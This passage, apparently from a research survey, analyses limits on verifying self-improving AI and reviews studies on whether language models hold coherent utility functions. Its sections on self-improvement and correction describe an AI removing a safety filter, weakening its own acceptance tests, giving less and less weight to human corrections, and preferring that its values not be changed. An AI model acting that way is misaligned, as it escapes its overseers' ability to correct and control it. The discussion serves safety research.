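The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Keeps its safety status after this rewrite" is a property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies to it.

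Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm could decide whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe after the rewrite, but this doesn't follow. In his example, the property is answering every input, and the rewrite produces a program that can answer only the input 0. If we know that the original program answers every input, we also know that the rewrite destroys the property. The only difficulty is finding out whether the original program had it.

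The stronger conclusion holds for some other rewrites. Suppose an AI consists of an inner program and a filter that stops the AI from ever printing a launch code, so we know it is safe with the filter. A rewrite that removes the filter is safe only if the inner program never prints the code, and no algorithm can decide this for every inner program. This example violates the second condition, because two AIs that behave identically with the filter might behave differently once it is removed. But that makes the example more realistic, since real rewrites change code and not just behaviour.

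The first condition is also restrictive. Many people would call a program safe if it never did anything, so the theorem does not directly cover a property such as "never causes harm".

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by other AIs would leave the same problem with the supervisor, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would be just as hard to verify. His theorem about this assumes that the supervisors also rewrite themselves in ways that could destroy the relevant property, but designers could keep the supervisors' code fixed. The supervisor might also be much simpler than the AI if the AI had to supply a proof with each rewrite, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

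### Gates for self-improvement

A self-improving AI also needs to know whether a rewrite is an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that accepts or rejects each proposed version. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else if it must always give an answer, any program can be a candidate, and there is no limit on how long a candidate can run.

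In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it prints "1" and 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0. The proposed version contains a copy of the gate, which decides whether to accept a rewrite, and runs that copy on itself. It prints "0" if the gate accepts it and "1" if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a version that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

Randomizing the gate doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Keeping its code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find but does not remove it. The theorem also covers a gate that only has to find one improvement among the candidates, if there is one.

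For goal preservation, wrongly accepting a rewrite matters more than wrongly rejecting one. An agent that rejects every rewrite preserves its utility function perfectly. An agent that accepts only rewrites with a valid proof of improvement, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, will also never accept a worse version if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that such an agent will miss infinitely many real improvements. Their result therefore does not rule out a cautious AI that keeps its goals and improves more slowly than it could.

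Time limits remove the contradiction. If each candidate has T steps to produce its answer and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, the gate can run them all. A candidate that ran the gate inside itself would use up its T steps before producing an answer. But the gate now guarantees only that the new version does better within the time limit.

Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over many rounds. Suppose the first version of an AI solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so its measured score is 0. The next version solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and gets one wrong. Its measured score rises to 1, but it can now solve only nine tasks. Each later version makes the same trade. After five rounds the AI solves five tasks quickly and gets the other five wrong, even though the gate correctly detected a higher measured score each time. No version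 had to deceive the gate or change its stated goal. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have revealed the decline.

### Rewrites that make learning harder

An AI can also rewrite itself into something that no longer learns reliably. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* measures this risk by the capacity of a set of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can classify in every possible way. Suppose an AI classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree 9 can match any labels on ten points, so a perfect match on ten points gives no evidence that the polynomial will classify an eleventh correctly.

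The central theorem is that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a limit on the combined capacity of all the rules it could reach by rewriting itself. The guarantee is that enough examples will bring its error close to the lowest that those rules allow, wherever the examples come from. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, and it covers one kind of rewrite at a time. For an AI whose actions affect what it sees next, the examples would often not be independent.

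Pursuing utility can push an agent past the limit. An agent that gains utility each time it raises the degree of its polynomials, without its fit to past examples ever getting worse, may keep raising the degree forever. The proof that this destroys learning uses a utility function that directly rewards capacity, so it doesn't show that ordinary goals would have the same effect. An agent could still cross the limit without such a reward if nothing stopped it from adding capacity.

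The proposed remedy accepts a rewrite only if it passes two tests. The new rules must belong to a set of limited capacity that the designers chose beforehand, and they must do clearly better than the old rules on separate examples. Suppose a measured error rate can be off by up to three percentage points, and the designers want each rewrite to reduce the true error by at least two points. They should then require a measured improvement of at least eight points, because the old and new measurements might each be off by three. If the AI starts with an error of 30% and the best available rule has an error of 10%, it can make at most ten such rewrites.

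This works only if the AI can't weaken the tests. Designers could put them outside the AI's control, or require that every change to the tests keep the limit on capacity. Whatever enforces that requirement would also need protection.

### Proof, testing and correction

None of the impossibility results prevents people from proving things about a particular program. Designers can choose programs that are easy to analyse and forbid rewrites they can't check. For instance, they might let an AI replace its sorting routine with any routine it can prove equivalent, and keep its utility function in a file it can't edit. This would preserve the function's code, though not necessarily its meaning or the AI's ability to act on it.

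The case for proof is strongest when an AI will rewrite itself many times without supervision. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the utility function, the function has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Raising this to 99% would require reducing the risk from each rewrite to about one in 100,000. Such a low risk would be hard to establish by testing alone.

Developers of self-improving systems have mostly chosen testing over proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that recent systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and external benchmarks. One common method is to let coding agents edit their own code, then build further versions from the ones that score well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score on a coding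 benchmark can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Similarly, a version that passed a benchmark for good behaviour might still produce worse-behaved successors.

Correction from outside could reduce the need to get every rewrite right. Suppose that in the earlier example people restored the original program every 20 steps, and the restored program was still within 0.01 of the best choice each time. The bound for an imperfect optimiser would then never rise above about 0.03, instead of reaching 20. Moser and colleagues' theorems cover only fully automated procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. People make mistakes, but they can use evidence that the AI's own tests leave out.

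For this to work, the AI has to remain correctable. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If it gradually gives less weight to corrections, it may keep doing its tasks well while the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Ordinary performance tests would not detect this. Designers could look for it by giving successive versions the same corrections and measuring how much each version's behaviour changes in situations the corrections did not cover.

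## Whether today's language models act as if they had one utility function

Researchers can test some of these claims on language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then to be useful assistants, and nobody writes down a utility function for the model to use at either stage. If a utility function still fits a model's choices, that is some evidence for the predictive view. Several groups looked for such a fit in 2025 and 2026, and their results conflict.

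### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported the result that most later studies respond to. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which they preferred, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times.

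A model might choose the kayak in eight answers out of ten, so a single number for each outcome isn't enough to describe its choices. Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if x has a mean of 1.5, y has a mean of 0.5 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the answers. If a model's preferences often ran in circles, no values would match them well.

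The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if the choices were random. More capable models also followed the expected utility rule more closely, in that the utility fitted to a gamble was nearer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

These results support the claim that a model acts as if it had a utility function, at least when it answers this kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues also have some evidence that a model contains a utility function. They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the fitted utilities. In larger models the probes did almost as well as the original fit. The model's activity therefore carries information about these utilities, but the model may not use that information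 to choose. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed.

Developers are unlikely to have chosen some of the fitted preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, found very consistent preferences in a narrower domain. GPT-5.1 compared every pair among 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. Its preferences were transitive in 99.78% of sampled triples, and a fitted utility function predicted which scenario it preferred in 92.79% of pairs. But many of the comparisons were probably easy, because a third of the scenarios followed an educational principle, a third were neutral and a third went against one.

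### Improving one of the options

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not fit new ones. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the earlier study and varied one property of each over seven steps, from worst to best, with the original at step 4. A model that prefers an average generator to some other outcome should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome.

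Ajayi and colleagues had each model choose between every step of 100 such ladders and the same 30 outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passed if it never went down. A curve that fell from 50% at step 4 to 48% at step 5 failed, even if it rose everywhere else.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

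| Model | Curves that passed, without reasoning | Curves that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that consistency grows with capability.

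Badly made ladders don't explain most of the failures, since GPT-5.4 chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 99% of the time when it compared them directly. Yet when it compared each step with the same third outcome, it often chose the worse step over that outcome more frequently than it chose the better step. The earlier tests could miss this failure of transitivity because they used a fixed list of outcomes.

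The pass mark is harsh because a single small dip fails a curve, even if the curve follows a rising trend, as most did. But it is also lenient because a flat curve passes, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the property at all would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat. That could be because the outcomes it compared were far apart in value, or because it didn't respond much to the improvements.

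### Rankings that change with the order of the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. The examples came in six groups, from more to less severe. The researchers presented each group to each model in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read each model's choice probabilities from the first token of its answer.

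In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. This is far more than chance would produce, because random choices would fit a ranking in only about 1 in 400 sets. There were only 8 sets in which the model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

But reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the most serious wrong in one order and the second least serious in the other. Some of the apparent structure could come from a bias towards one position. If the principles always came in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the sequence would reverse the ranking.

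When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An invented example shows how averaging can produce such a ranking. Its numbers are probabilities of choosing the first-named option.

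| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reversed order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The preferences form a cycle in each order, but their average ranks A above B and B above C. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning, which might have made them less consistent.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues had also averaged over the two orders. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argued that a model expresses indifference this way when it has to pick one of two letters. Averaging turns such answers into a tie, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better with it.

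In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) classify the same behaviour differently. They count an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, along with replies such as "undecidable". According to the economist Andrews, they found widespread violations of the four axioms, and fewer in models that reasoned for longer. However, they told the models to maximise money in the tests of continuity and independence, so those tests measure how well a model applies a given goal, not whether it has consistent goals of its own.

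A tie could come from indifference or from a preferential gap, and a good fit doesn't show which. In the earlier example, suppose the fitted means are 0 for the egg, 0.5 for the egg plus a dollar and 0.25 for the album, and the variance is 0.01 for both egg options and 25 for the album. The formula then predicts that the model will almost always choose the egg plus a dollar over the egg, but will choose the album about half the time against either. An agent with a preferential gap might choose this way too, and the gap would appear in the fitted function as a large variance.

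In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. Depending on the model, these two answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses.

They also checked whether a model's ranking of abstract values matched its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both settings. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both settings, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below because so few definite choices were left.

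These models seem to have firm preferences in some comparisons and to leave many others open, and a forced choice hides the difference. But a model that answers "Depends" may not have a preferential gap. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, and the model might have a definite preference once it knew the details. Slightly improving one option would help distinguish these possibilities. Mahajan and colleagues let models decline, and Ajayi and colleagues improved the options, but neither study did both.

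### Whether the preferences guide action

An agent that maximised a utility function would also work towards the outcomes it ranked highly. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but the test covered only what the models said they would choose, not what they would do.

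Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a particular group. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, so the models were consistent in the usual sense.

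The researchers then had each model write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

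| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes had no detectable effect. They also didn't produce better work than offering nothing. The other rows rule out some simple explanations, because they show that the models could write better or worse than usual, that the judges could tell the difference, and that a description of what the sponsor would fund could affect the quality.

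A model might have cared about the outcomes but not believed in the sponsor. Or it might have tried equally hard to save lives in any group, though this fits badly with the finding that offering nothing worked just as well. The experiment also measured only writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

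A model's preferences can also differ between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found that even minor changes of context could substantially alter the preferences a model expressed.

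This evidence counts mainly against the claim that a model has one central utility function. The function that fits a model's answers may be one of several that operate in different situations, much as Pope suggested for values in general. In some situations it may not affect what the model does.

### Wrong goals and inconsistent errors

If a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, its mistakes should follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for one by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

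error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

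The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to inconsistency rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. On exam questions and programming tasks, the share was higher even when longer attempts were compared with shorter ones at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the data there were noisy.

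In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there over many steps. The researchers conclude that advanced AI will often fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and is less likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

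The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the share rises from 40% to 75% even though both kinds of error have fallen. Variance is also weak evidence about goals, because a model that always aimed at the right answer would still give inconsistent answers if it had to guess on hard questions.

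The tasks mostly had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly what the study measured. They worry that bias would come to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue it more accurately. So the study is evidence against a stable wrong goal behind these errors, but it is much weaker evidence about models with badly chosen training objectives.

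### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can reduce some of this inconsistency. Averaging a model's answers over several attempts lowers the variance, although an agent usually can't repeat an action that has already changed the world. Developers could also train the model to satisfy the axioms, as Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality*.

A representation theorem guarantees that if choices satisfy certain axioms, some objective explains them. Developers could therefore generate choice problems, check the model's answers against the axioms and penalise violations. They wouldn't need to know the model's objective or have people label the right answers.

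One of the penalties applies to probabilities and equals the guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, from the best Dutch book against the model. If a model gives a coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance of tails, the penalty is 0.15.

A second penalty applies to spending. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and the model spends $10 on two apples and four oranges. The prices then swap, and it spends $10 on four apples and two oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so each choice implies that it strictly prefers the basket it bought. No utility function that always values more fruit can explain both choices. The contradiction disappears only if we assume that the model compared its choice only with baskets costing less than 80% of its budget, so the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain a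 series of investments.

Andrews would also penalise a model for changing its answer when a problem was reworded or reordered. This would directly target the instability that Wasson and colleagues found.

Ordinary training may have a similar effect. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its probabilities more consistent, even though the training did not reward consistency. The coherence argument predicts this, at least for beliefs. But Andrews also cites a study by Wen in which telling models to act as specialists, such as economists, made their spending choices less consistent.

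How closely future models resemble expected-utility agents may therefore depend partly on what developers reward. Some developers might penalise every departure from the axioms, while others might want to keep a particular one, like the researchers who trained models to have a preferential gap about shutdown. Andrews points out that full expected utility theory also rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference some people would want an AI to have. A model that passed every test of the axioms could still have terrible goals, since the axioms don't restrict what it values.

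### Whether models would keep their values

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model tends to keep its utility function. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and fitted utilities to these futures as they had to the other outcomes. If a model gives a fall in poverty a utility of 3 and a kayak a utility of 1, a future in which it prefers the kayak is a reversal of severity 2. The more capable the model, the more it disfavored severe reversals in its answers.

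This is what we would expect from goal preservation. But the researchers say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. A model could give a low rank to a future in which its values are different and still do nothing to stop its developers from retraining it.

Developers can change these preferences. In the same study, the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model had no way to prevent this, so we can't infer from the experiment what a model would do if it had a choice.

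None of these studies tests whether a model's utilities stay stable when it modifies itself, because no model in them could edit its own parameters, choose its training data or design a successor. An experiment could let a model select the data for training its next version, repeat this over many versions, and fit utilities to each one. Given what Zhou and Ackerman found, it would have to measure the versions' actions as well as their answers. A drift in the utilities would be evidence against goal preservation only if each version could foresee how its choice of data would change the next, and a language model might not be able to.
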